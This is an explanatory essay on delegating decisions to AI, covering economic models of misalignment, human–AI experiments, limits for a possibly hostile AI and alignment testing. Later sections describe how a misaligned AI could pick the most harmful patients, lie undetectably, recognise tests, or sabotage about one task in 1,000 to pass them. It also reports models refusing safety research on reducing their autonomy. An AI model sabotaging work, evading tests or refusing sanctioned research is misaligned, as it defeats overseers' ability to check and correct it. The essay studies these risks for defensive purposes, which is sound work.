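A more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions even if human effort stays the same. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies a principal who designs an algorithm, sees its prediction in each case, and then either acts on it or passes the case to a human. The human has private information but weighs the possible mistakes differently than the principal does.

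One of Xu's examples is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to score reports of maltreatment. Reports that score above certain thresholds automatically lead to an investigation, and a social worker decides whether to investigate the rest. Suppose the county counts a missed case of maltreatment as a loss of 7 and a needless investigation as a loss of 3. The county then wants to investigate whenever the probability of maltreatment is above 30%. The social worker finds investigations burdensome and opens one only when she thinks the probability is at least 50%. She also has her own evidence from phone calls and earlier visits, which correctly indicates whether there was maltreatment 80% of the time.

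Xu proves that the county gains by handing over a case only if it would make the same decision as the social worker whatever her evidence turned out to be. Her estimate must end up at 50% or more if the evidence is worrying and below 30% if it is reassuring. If her estimate could land between 30% and 50%, where the two disagree, the county does at least as well by deciding for itself. With these numbers, it should hand over reports that the algorithm scores between 20% and 63%, investigate everything above that range, and drop everything below it, which is close to what Allegheny County does.

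A better-informed human isn't always a better person to delegate to. Suppose the score is 70%. A social worker with no evidence of her own would investigate every such case, as the county wants. One whose evidence is right 80% of the time would drop the cases where it was reassuring, even though the probability in those cases would still be 37% and the county would want them investigated. The county's expected loss would rise from 0.90 to 1.16 per case. If her evidence were right 90% of the time, the loss would fall to 0.58, because reassuring evidence would bring the probability down to 21%, and the county would agree to drop the case. In Xu's model, more information can hurt the principal only if the principal has to delegate and isn't free to take the decision back.

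The best algorithm may give less information than it could. Suppose 30 of every 100 reports involve maltreatment. The most accurate algorithm available gives 25 reports a score of 75% and the other 75 a score of 15%. The county investigates the first group. In the second group, even worrying evidence raises the social worker's estimate to only 41%, so she drops every report, including about 11 that involve maltreatment.

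| Arrangement | Cost to the county per 100 reports |
|---|---|
| Most accurate algorithm | 97.5 |
| No algorithm | 84.0 |
| Algorithm that flags fewer reports | 75.8 |
| Most accurate algorithm, social worker who shares the county's threshold | 72.8 |

The third row shows the best the county can do with this social worker. The algorithm gives the low score to about a quarter of the reports it could have flagged, so a low score now means 20% instead of 15%. Worrying evidence then raises the social worker's estimate to 50%, and she investigates. A county would struggle to defend an algorithm that deliberately left high-risk children unflagged, and Xu notes that people who detected this might stop trusting the algorithm. The last row suggests that the county would do better to make investigations less of a burden for its staff, if it can.

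Xu also concludes that rules requiring a human to decide every case can make decisions worse, and cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as an example. The Act generally doesn't require this, but the conclusion applies to an organisation that complies by sending every case to a person.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Experiments with recruiters, radiologists and fact-checkers are relevant to these predictions. In all of them, people made the final decision on every case they saw. The experiments can therefore show whether people try less when they work with a better AI, but not whether they try less when the AI has authority, which is the central comparison in Athey and colleagues' model.

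Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter decided whether to interview each of 44 applicants for a software job, judging only their mathematical ability. The first 12 applications were for practice. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or nearly always, and he told those with an AI how accurate it was. The figures below add his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

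| Recruiter's help | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate AI | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate AI | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Nearly perfect AI | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and they followed its advice more often (74% of the time against 53%). Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI made them try less. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, and the small difference is well within the range of chance. The number of sections they opened in each application didn't differ significantly either. In Athey and colleagues' model, people try hardest with no AI, so the 75% AI should have reduced effort too. Instead, recruiters who had it spent ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI. Perhaps they distrusted it and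 used the extra time to work out whether to overrule it.

The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weaker still. The gap of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point score that gave more credit for confident correct answers. On that measure, recruiters with the 75% AI averaged 7.37 and those with the 85% AI averaged 7.16, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate. He points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other read that its AI had performed "well" and made "some". The wording alone might have produced the result. He is more optimistic about the finding about time.

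Collins also compares the recruiters with the AI working alone. Recruiters who used the 85% accurate AI were right 74% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its decisions. Even those with the nearly perfect AI, who had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases, overruled it often enough to lose about 15 percentage points of accuracy. On this task, the recruiters' main problem was intervening too much.

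Which AI helped more seems to have depended on the recruiter's experience. Among recruiters who described themselves as highly experienced, the 75% AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points and the 85% AI by 1.0. Among the others, the 75% AI raised it by 0.4 points and the 85% AI by 2.5. The groups are small and most of the individual estimates are not statistically significant, but the pattern fits Dell'Acqua's explanation that experienced people are more likely to think for themselves, which helps most when the AI is often wrong.

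Dell'Acqua's own model explains why checking might stop suddenly as an AI improves. A recruiter can examine an application properly, which takes effort but always gives the right answer, or just follow the AI. Suppose the effort is as unwelcome to him as a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is 85% sure of every answer, he checks them all and is always right. If it is 95% sure of every answer, he checks none and is right 95% of the time. Accuracy falls by five percentage points, but after subtracting 0.10 for the effort of checking, the result with the better AI is worth more, 0.95 against 0.90. If the company pays for its recruiters' time, it may be happy for them to stop checking.

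### Radiologists who had the right information and misused it

People working with an AI can also do badly when they look carefully enough but combine the information wrongly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. Along with the X-rays, the radiologists saw the AI's estimated probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history (which the AI had not seen), both, or neither. The researchers judged each diagnosis against the combined opinion of five specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

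The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. They moved their estimates towards the AI's, which helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Showing them the clinical history did improve their diagnoses, so they could make good use of information the AI didn't have.

Agarwal and colleagues find that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a radiologist starts out thinking illness and health equally likely, and a shadow on the X-ray raises her estimate of illness to 70%. If the AI then reports 70% because of the same shadow, she should stay at 70%, but if she treated the report as separate evidence she would go up to 84%. According to the study, a radiologist who only gave the AI too little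 weight would still be better off than with no AI. The AI's help can do harm only if she also treats its prediction as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory of this mistake, in which the effect of AI advice depends on how capable the AI is and how far its knowledge overlaps with the human's.

These errors need a different remedy from lost effort. A worse AI might make radiologists pay more attention, but it wouldn't teach them to avoid counting the same shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct the mistakes, a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and seldom to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The results are also evidence that misaligned preferences aren't the only reason teams of humans and AI disappoint. Xu tends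 to treat them as the only reason, but Xu's model assumes that the human combines the evidence correctly.

### A direct test of whether to withhold information

If better AI predictions reduce people's effort enough, an organisation should blur or hide them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* with people who judged statements true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers measured how often people were right at each probability level.

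Whether it helps to hide information depends on the shape of the resulting curve. Suppose the AI gives one statement a 60% chance of being true and another 90%. The organisation could show people both figures or tell them only that the average is 75%. If the curve bends upwards, people are right more often, on average, when they see 60% and 90% than when they see 75% twice. If people's effort drops enough when the AI is confident, the curve could bend the other way, and it would then be better to show only the average.

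People put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the theory predicts. But this had little effect on how much they knew, and the curve still bent upwards. On this task, the organisation should show people all the information the AI can provide. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with Athey and colleagues' theory and Dell'Acqua's results, both of which allow for cases where a less informative AI is better.

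People again gave the AI too little weight. When it was confident, they were right less often than if they had simply accepted its answer. The fact-checking study attributes this almost entirely to overconfidence in their own judgement rather than distrust of the AI. The best arrangement was therefore to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave the uncertain statements to people. Showing people the AI's predictions for the uncertain statements made almost no difference, because an uncertain prediction gives them little information.

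This divides the work as in the purchasing example where the AI went first. It avoids most of the loss of effort because people never see the cases where they would be tempted to try less.

*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) reports a second round that checked these conclusions. The plan was for 2,000 participants to judge eight statements under each arrangement. Accuracy in each of the five arrangements tested came within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction from the first round. When people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's predictions clearly helped, and a simple three-level signal did about as well as exact probabilities.

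The approach can also predict results for newer AI systems without new participants, provided people respond to a given probability the same way whichever system produces it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would greatly reduce the share of statements that the best arrangement leaves to people, though it would still be substantial. That arrangement would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything, so an organisation checking such statements with an AI that good would lose very little accuracy even if its people stopped trying.

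## How closely must an AI share our values before we delegate to it?

A principal who knows an AI's bias and error can compare them with her own error, but most people who buy an AI system know neither. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Levinstein and their co-authors let the principal be uncertain about what the AI believes, what it values, and what options are open to it (its reach). They distinguish universal delegation, where she is willing to hand over any decision, from context-specific delegation, where she hands over only certain kinds. The two require very different degrees of alignment.

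### Trusting the AI's beliefs

Suppose first that the AI shares its owner's values completely, so only its beliefs could cause trouble. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) worked out when someone should give such an adviser power of attorney, which means preferring the adviser's choice to her own in every possible decision. She should do so exactly when she has what they call total trust: for every quantity and every number t, if she learns that the adviser's estimate of the quantity is at least t, her own estimate becomes at least t as well.

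To see why the shoe-shop owner needs this much trust, suppose that whenever the AI expects a promotion to earn €10,000 or more, she expects only €8,000. She could instead rent out the display space for a guaranteed sum just under €10,000. The AI would choose the promotion in exactly the weeks when it expected at least €10,000. By her estimate she would lose nearly €2,000 each time, so she would do better to take the rent every week.

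Total trust is also enough, which is easiest to see with two options. The AI chooses the promotion if it expects the promotion to earn at least as much as the rent. If she totally trusts the AI, learning that it expects this would make her expect it too, so she never expects its choice to be worse.

The owner can let the AI decide without adopting its opinions. In an example adapted from Herrmann and colleagues, she thinks quiet and busy weeks are equally likely. Before every quiet week, the AI is 80% sure the week will be quiet, and before every busy week, it is 90% sure the week will be busy. If she heard either figure, she would know which kind of week was coming, so she would be more confident than the AI. She should still let it decide, because if she bet €1 at even odds on the kind of week without hearing the AI's figure, she would expect to break even, while the AI would win every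 time.

### Why handing over everything requires near-perfect alignment

Herrmann and colleagues then allow the AI's values to differ from the owner's. They prove that she should be willing to delegate every decision only if, whenever she would prefer one action to another after learning what the AI believes and wants, the AI would prefer it too.

The proof starts from a single disagreement. Suppose that if the AI had a certain set of beliefs and goals, it would choose action A, while the person delegating, knowing it had them, would choose action B. Suppose also that she faces a choice between two options. If the AI has those beliefs and goals, one option leads to A and the other to B. If it doesn't, both lead to the same harmless outcome. The choice matters only in the case where they disagree, so she would do better to decide for herself, even if the AI is far more accurate on other questions.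 A single disagreement therefore rules out delegating every decision to the AI.

A limited class of decisions may not include any such decisions. In one of the paper's examples, someone thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. An AI that shares her values will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She believes the AI is much too cautious, and that it always rains when the AI says 60% and never rains when it says 40%. She will have to accept or refuse a bet on rain at odds she doesn't yet know. She should let the AI decide. If the odds are close to even, the AI will accept exactly when it is going to rain. At other odds, it will do what she would have done without its forecast.

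She and the AI can still disagree. Suppose a bet wins €10 if it rains and loses €90 if it doesn't. If the AI forecast a 60% chance of rain, it would refuse the bet, but the same forecast would make her certain of rain, so she would want to accept. The AI's refusal does her no harm if the class contains only ordinary bets on rain, because she would have refused too without the forecast. But suppose the class also included a version of the bet that is void unless the AI forecasts 60%. The AI would refuse it, but she would accept and expect to gain €5, since there is a 50% chance of that forecast. She can therefore hand over every ordinary bet on rain, but not every bet whose terms depend on the AI's forecast.

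The theorem assumes that both parties maximise expected value and that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and goals. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may have inconsistent preferences. They argue that if universal delegation is this demanding with a rational and transparent agent, it can only be harder with an opaque one.

### What a limited class of decisions can tolerate

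For one kind of decision, the owner can compare expected payoffs. In the paper's main example, a box is worth −5, 3 or 8 to her with equal probability, and someone must decide whether to open it. Leaving it closed is worth 0. If she decides alone, she should open it, for an expected payoff of 2.00.

An AI can first look into a different box and rule out one of the two wrong values. But it values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, and she can't tell which.

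| Value the AI rules out | Average of the other two | Aligned AI | AI that overvalues opening by 4 | AI that undervalues opening by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves closed |
| 8 | −1 | Leaves closed | Opens | Leaves closed |
| Owner's expected payoff | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

The AI's information is worth 0.33 to her if it is aligned. The two misaligned versions average 1.92, so misalignment loses her 0.42. That is more than the information is worth, so she should decide for herself. The paper reaches the same conclusion with a different score, but its total for the AI's gains leaves out two rows of its table, which makes delegation look much worse than it is.

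A difference in values does harm only if it changes a choice. An AI that overvalued opening a box by less than 1, or undervalued it by less than 1.5, would make the same choices as an aligned one. In a larger class of decisions, smaller differences can change a choice. If some boxes were worth −0.5, for example, an AI that overvalued opening them by 0.6 would open them.

The owner also doesn't need to be sure that the AI is aligned. Let p be the chance that it chooses as an aligned AI would, and suppose that otherwise it is one of the two misaligned versions. Delegating is better than deciding alone when

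2.33p + 1.92(1 − p) > 2,

which means that p must be above 0.2. A one-in-five chance is enough because an aligned AI would gain her 0.33, while a misaligned one would cost her only 0.08. As with the purchasing manager's unchecked orders, the general rule is that p must be above h/(g + h), where g is what an aligned AI would gain her and h is what a misaligned one would cost her. The required confidence therefore depends on what a misaligned AI could do with the particular decision.

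### When the AI has options that its owner lacks

An AI that can do more than its owner will face different decisions. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a person who can open only three kinds of box, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She meets each equally often, opens the first two and leaves the third closed, so her average payoff is 0.67 per decision. An AI with the same beliefs and values can also open two other kinds, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. If it meets all five equally often, its average payoff is 1.90. Delegating would be worthwhile even if the AI's fee, or its misalignment, reduced her payoff by up to 1.23 per decision.

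Greater reach can also make things worse. The table adds an AI that overvalues opening any box by 4 and a case where the two extra boxes are worth −3 each.

| | Same three boxes | Two good boxes added | Two bad boxes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 0.67 | 1.90 | 0.40 |
| AI that overvalues opening by 4 | 0.11 | 1.57 | −1.13 |

With the good boxes, the misaligned AI does much better than the owner's own 0.67. With the bad ones, it loses her money because it opens boxes that she would never have come across. The aligned AI leaves the bad boxes closed, but its average still falls because two decisions in five now bring in nothing. If the bad boxes were added to the usual ones instead of replacing some of them, that fall would disappear, but the misaligned AI would still lose money on them.

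In practice, an AI may be able to manipulate people in ways its owner can't, or it may enter high-stakes automated negotiations that she would never have started. If the shoe-shop owner let her budget system sign contracts with advertisers, it might obtain discounts she could never get, or commit her to five years of television advertising.

### Whether anyone needs to delegate every decision

Most people never need universal delegation. Dorst and colleagues observe that most real-life deference is local, as when people trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Herrmann and colleagues point out that patients delegate to doctors who spend less time on their case than the patients would like.

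The universal standard also treats a trivial disagreement the same as a disastrous one. The budget system from the baseline model fails this standard because it would choose €50,000 over €40,000 in a week when €40,000 was right. Yet the owner does far better by letting it set the budget than by deciding alone. Even an owner who can't list every decision in advance only needs the AI to do well on average across the decisions likely to arise. Herrmann and colleagues use this weaker test in the rest of their paper.

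The strict standard matters more when other people can influence which decisions arise. If a seller discovered that an AI overvalued opening boxes by 4, he could offer it only boxes worth −3, and it would accept them all. A disagreement that would rarely matter by chance could then come up every day. An owner who can't take back her authority also has reason to be stricter, because her AI will eventually face decisions nobody considered when she delegated.

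### Estimating how well aligned an AI is

To use the expected-value test, the owner needs estimates of the AI's accuracy, values and reach. Accuracy is the easiest to estimate. Dorst and colleagues prove that someone totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when they expect the expert's estimate to be more accurate than their own on every reasonable score. A score is reasonable if people expect to do best on it by reporting what they really think. The owner can therefore score the AI's past sales forecasts against her own. She should use several scores, because in one of the paper's examples an expert does better on the popular squared-error score and still doesn't deserve total trust.

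The AI's values are harder to estimate, because a bad choice may come from a false belief or from a different goal. If the budget system overspends, it may be overestimating demand, or it may give more weight to sales than to profit. The owner can ignore the difference while the system only sets budgets, since she bears the same loss either way. But she needs to know the cause to predict how the system would handle a new kind of decision. Better data would correct the overestimate but not the preference for sales.

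Evaluators try to find out how closely an AI system shares our values by giving it opportunities to misbehave. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four leading 2025 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and worked on tasks where it could have sabotaged safety research. The evaluators found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help with research they described as concerning, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy.

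The same study shows why a test that finds no sabotage is hard to interpret. When the models could reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Souly and colleagues warn that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of escaping detection. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that if a system's behaviour depends on cues that it is in a test, no finite amount of behavioural testing can establish its alignment.

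Suppose the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI is misaligned, and her test exposes 90% of misaligned systems. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. But if half of all misaligned systems would recognise the test and behave well, and the test exposes 90% of the rest, a clean result lowers it only to 12%. Repeating the same kind of test can never bring it below 11%, because the systems that recognise the test will always pass. By the rule above, even after many clean results she should delegate only decisions where the harm from a misaligned AI would be less than eight times the benefit from an aligned one.

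### Why learning by trial fails when the stakes are high

The owner could also let the AI make some decisions, make others herself, and gradually move towards whichever works better. In preliminary simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm that did this generally settled on the better arrangement, as long as the payoffs did not vary too much.

Learning which arrangement is better can still be slow. In the box example, deciding alone is better by only 0.08 per box, while a single box can be worth anything from −5 to 8. The owner would have to try each arrangement on about 27,000 boxes before she could expect the difference to be twice its standard error. About 5,900 boxes would be enough if she opened every box herself and recorded what the AI would have done. Either way, the delay hardly matters, because using the wrong arrangement makes so little difference to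 her results.

Slow learning is dangerous when the AI makes rare but very expensive mistakes. Suppose an AI gains a company €10 on most decisions but loses it €1 million once in every 10,000. On average, the company loses about €90 per decision. Yet a trial of 1,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of ending without a €1 million loss, and the AI would seem to be a clear success. If the loss did happen during the trial, the company would discover the risk only after losing the money.

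Some mistakes are also permanent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms essentially try everything and see what works, which makes sense only if every mistake is recoverable. In standard theory, the goal is a low average number of mistakes. But when a single mistake can be catastrophic, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances of surviving each decision. An AI with a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per decision has only a 37% chance of avoiding one over 1,000 decisions, and almost no chance over 10,000.

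Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in the worst case, it must either keep asking at a steady rate or become nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The learner can ask less and less often and still become almost as safe as the mentor if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) develops this idea for agents that ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar.

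These guarantees cover algorithms designed to ask for help. An AI whose goals differ from ours may have a reason not to ask. The language model in Arghal and colleagues' experiment reported high confidence on more than half of the tasks it was likely to fail, so it would often have continued without help.

Herrmann and colleagues recommend calculating in advance for high-stakes decisions, since trial and error is too risky. But the calculation requires a value for p, and the owner has the least evidence about p in those cases. She can start with decisions that are easy to reverse, although good behaviour there is weak evidence that the AI won't misbehave when more is at stake. She can also limit what the AI may do and what information it receives. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how to set both limits, given the trade-off between the risk from a misaligned AI and the benefits of an aligned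 one.

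## How should an AI be limited when it may be working against us?

A spending cap protects an owner against a system that errs in a known direction, but a system working against her could choose the most damaging amount below the cap. In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang study a principal who can't tell whether her AI is on her side. She can restrict what information it sees and fix how many people it treats.

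Suppose the principal is a hospital with a drug that helps some patients and harms others. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the drug helps them and −1 if it harms them, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Past records show what share of each age group benefits, but not which patients do. An AI might be able to identify those patients using scans, genetic tests or doctors' notes.

The hospital sets the share of each age group that the AI must treat (the treatment rate), and the AI picks the patients. The hospital also limits how revealing the AI's information can be by setting a lower and an upper bound on any patient's chance of benefiting, given that information. With bounds of 0 and 1, the information might show for certain whether the drug will help someone. If both bounds equal the group's average, the information reveals nothing more about who in the group will benefit.

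Within those bounds, the hospital doesn't know how the information relates to the drug's effects. Its best-case payoff assumes that the information turns out to be as useful as the bounds allow and that the AI uses it to help. Its worst-case payoff assumes that a hostile AI uses the information to do as much harm as the bounds allow. The hospital puts a weight of η on the worst case and maximises

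η × (worst case) + (1 − η) × (best case).

A more cautious hospital has a higher η. The worst case includes both a hostile AI and bad luck about what the information reveals, so η is not simply the probability that the AI is hostile.

### When the AI can see everything

Take 900 patients aged 18 to 39, of whom the drug would help 400 and harm 500. The baseline success rate is 4/9. Suppose the hospital gives the AI unrestricted information and has it treat 400 patients. An aligned AI would treat exactly the 400 who benefit, for a payoff of 400. A hostile one would treat 400 of those the drug harms, for a payoff of −400. If η is 5/8, the hospital's weighted payoff is

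(5/8)(−400) + (3/8)(400) = −100,

or −1/9 per patient. It would do better to treat nobody.

Lowering the treatment rate limits the harm a hostile AI can do, but it reduces the possible benefit equally. Each patient the AI chooses to treat adds 1 to the payoff if the AI is aligned and subtracts 1 if it is hostile, so treating only 40 patients would yield 40 at best and −40 at worst.

The same trade-off appears when most patients benefit. Suppose the drug would help 700 of 1,000 patients aged 40 to 75 and harm the other 300. Treating everyone has a payoff of 400. If the AI must treat 700 patients, an aligned AI treats the 700 the drug helps, for a payoff of 700. A hostile AI treats the 300 the drug harms and must also treat 400 patients the drug helps, for a payoff of 100. Compared with treating everyone, using the AI gains 300 if it is aligned and loses 300 if it is hostile. With unrestricted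 information, the hospital should therefore use the AI only if η is below one half.

The treatment rate still matters, because without one a hostile AI could treat all 500 of the younger patients the drug harms. The September 2025 version of *Friend or Foe* had no such rate. The AI reported how patients' characteristics related to the drug's success, and the hospital treated everyone whose reported chance of benefiting was at least one half. Suppose 40 patients in 100 benefit, and a blood test is positive for exactly those 40. A hostile AI could report that the 60 patients with negative results have a two-thirds chance of benefiting and the other 40 have none. That agrees with the known success rate of 40%, so the hospital can't detect the lie, and it treats 60 patients the drug harms. If the hospital had fixed the number of patients treated at 40, the AI could have harmed at most 40.

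Organisations also use quotas to control people. Fudenberg and Liang name Frankel's *Selecting applicants* (2021) as the closest earlier work on delegation. In that paper, a firm caps the share of applicants that a hiring manager may accept. Quotas are easier to check than individual decisions, and US regulators already look at hiring and loan-approval rates by group to decide what needs further review.

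### Limiting what the AI can find out

The hospital can improve the trade-off by restricting the AI's information. Suppose the hospital gives the AI only information that can't single out younger patients with less than a one-third chance of benefiting, though it may still identify patients who are certain to benefit. The bounds are then 1/3 and 1. The hospital also lowers the treatment rate to 1/6, or 150 patients.

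In the best case, all 150 benefit, for a payoff of 150. In the worst case, the AI chooses patients with a one-third chance, so the drug helps 50 and harms 100, for a payoff of −50. The weighted payoff is

(5/8)(−50) + (3/8)(150) = 25,

or 1/36 per patient. The figure of 150 is the largest number who could be certain to benefit if everyone else had a one-third chance, since 150 plus a third of 750 makes 400.

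The table shows what happens with other lower bounds, using the largest useful treatment rate for each.

| Lower bound on a patient's chance | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted payoff (η = 5/8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 400 | −400 | −100 |
| 20% | 275 | 275 | −165 | 0 |
| 33% | 150 | 150 | −50 | 25 |
| 37.5% | 100 | 100 | −25 | 22 |
| 44% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the lower bound makes each treated patient safer from a hostile AI, but it also reduces the number an aligned AI can be sure of helping. For a group with a baseline success rate p below one half, the best lower bound is

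1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)),

as long as this is between 0 and p. With p = 4/9 and η = 5/8, it is exactly 1/3.

The hospital should not lower the upper bound as well, because strong evidence that the drug will work lets it help people while exposing few of them to the AI's choices. If the hospital also hid evidence that a patient had more than a two-thirds chance of benefiting, an aligned AI could no longer find patients who were certain to benefit. It would do best by treating 300 patients with a two-thirds chance, for a payoff of 100, while a hostile AI could treat 300 with a one-third chance, for a payoff of −100.

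In the older group, the restriction is reversed. Without an AI, the hospital would treat everyone, so the AI's job is to find patients to leave out. It should see evidence of any strength that the drug will harm a patient, but not strong evidence that the drug will help. With η at 5/8, the best upper bound is about 75%, and the AI leaves out about 65 of the 1,000 patients. In the best case, the drug would have harmed all 65, so the hospital gains 65 compared with treating everyone. In the worst case, the drug would have helped three quarters of them, and the hospital loses about 32.

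### Which groups to start with

*Friend or Foe* adds patients over 75, of whom the drug helps only one in ten. In every group, a hospital with a low η gives the AI unrestricted information. As η rises, the hospital first restricts the information and eventually stops using the AI.

| Age group | Baseline success rate | Distance from one half | Restrict information when η is above | Stop using the AI when η reaches |
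|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The hospital should adopt the AI first, and drop it last, for groups whose success rate is closest to one half. With η again at 5/8, the table of lower bounds shows that using the AI is worthwhile only if every patient it might treat has more than a 20% chance of benefiting. The lower bound on that chance cannot exceed the group's average. The younger group averages 44%, so its bound could be well above 20%, but the oldest group averages 10%, so its bound cannot reach 20%. The hospital should therefore use the AI for the two younger groups and treat nobody over 75.

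This rule is easy to apply, because the hospital needs only each group's baseline success rate. The reference point of 50% is right only if the benefit and harm are equally large. If the harm were three times the benefit, the hospital should treat a patient only when the chance of success was above 75%. It would then rank groups by an adjusted distance from 75%, although the paper doesn't give the ranking for groups between 50% and 75%.

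### What these limits cost, and how they can fail

As with the possibly hostile adviser described earlier, preparing for the worst is too cautious if the AI has only a small bias. Suppose the AI's vendor earns a fee for each treated patient, so the system favors treating too many people but otherwise prefers those who benefit. If the hospital fixes the number treated at 400, the system can't treat anyone extra, so it chooses the 400 patients the drug helps. A hospital that prepared for a hostile AI, with η at 5/8, would treat only 150 patients and lose at least 250 of the 400 benefits. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems to future work.

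The hospital may also be wrong about what its information reveals. If it believed no patient's chance was below one third, but the AI could find 150 patients the drug was certain to harm, the worst case would be −150 instead of −50. The weighted payoff would fall from 25 to −37.5, and the hospital would have done better without the AI. The treatment rate would still have limited the loss to 150, which is a good reason to combine the two limits.

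Such mistakes seem likely with rich data. Fudenberg and Liang motivate their limits partly by the ability of AI systems to find patterns and draw inferences that the people using them can't check. That ability also makes it hard to know how much an AI can learn from a scan or a page of doctors' notes. They acknowledge that their bounds are abstract and suggest deriving them from the statistical properties of particular inputs. Until someone does this, a hospital worried about its AI would be safer giving it a few simple test results whose meaning doctors already understand, even though an aligned AI could do less with them.

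### Tests that the AI can't tell from real use

The limits described so far don't require the hospital to find out whether its AI is hostile. Tests might show this if the AI couldn't recognise them. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a principal who can make tests look exactly like real use and prevent the AI from remembering them. A developer can do this by running many copies of an AI or resetting it after each test, whereas human employees would remember being tested.

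In their model, a misaligned AI gains R if it misbehaves in real use and loses 1 if it has to behave well there. If the principal doesn't deploy it, it gets nothing. Every situation looks the same to the AI, so it has to behave well with the same probability, q, in all of them. If the principal deploys it only after it has behaved well in N tests, its expected payoff is

qᴺ × [(1 − q)R − q].

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the second is what it can expect afterwards. Its best choice is

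q = [N/(N + 1)] × [R/(R + 1)].

Suppose R is 1. A misaligned AI then has a 25% chance of passing one test, about a 5% chance of passing three, and a 0.04% chance of passing ten. It behaves well somewhat more often as the number of tests grows, but never more than half the time, because then it would lose by being deployed. An aligned AI always passes, so enough tests will separate aligned from misaligned AIs almost perfectly.

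A misaligned AI is harder to catch in testing if it sabotages its work less often. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a coding assistant that takes 1,000 tests and then does 10,000 real jobs. A misaligned version gains whenever it leaves a security hole in real code and loses nothing by writing secure code. Its best plan is to sabotage about one task in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing every test. If it passes, it leaves about ten security holes in real code.

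If the company initially thought there was a 50% chance that the assistant was misaligned, a clean record should lower that only to 27%. If it had instead assumed that a misaligned assistant sabotages a fixed 1% of jobs, it would have put the chance at less than 1 in 20,000. Running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 would leave a misaligned assistant's chance of passing at 37%, because it would sabotage jobs less often. But the expected number of security holes would fall from ten to one, so testing can limit the damage even when it fails to expose the AI.

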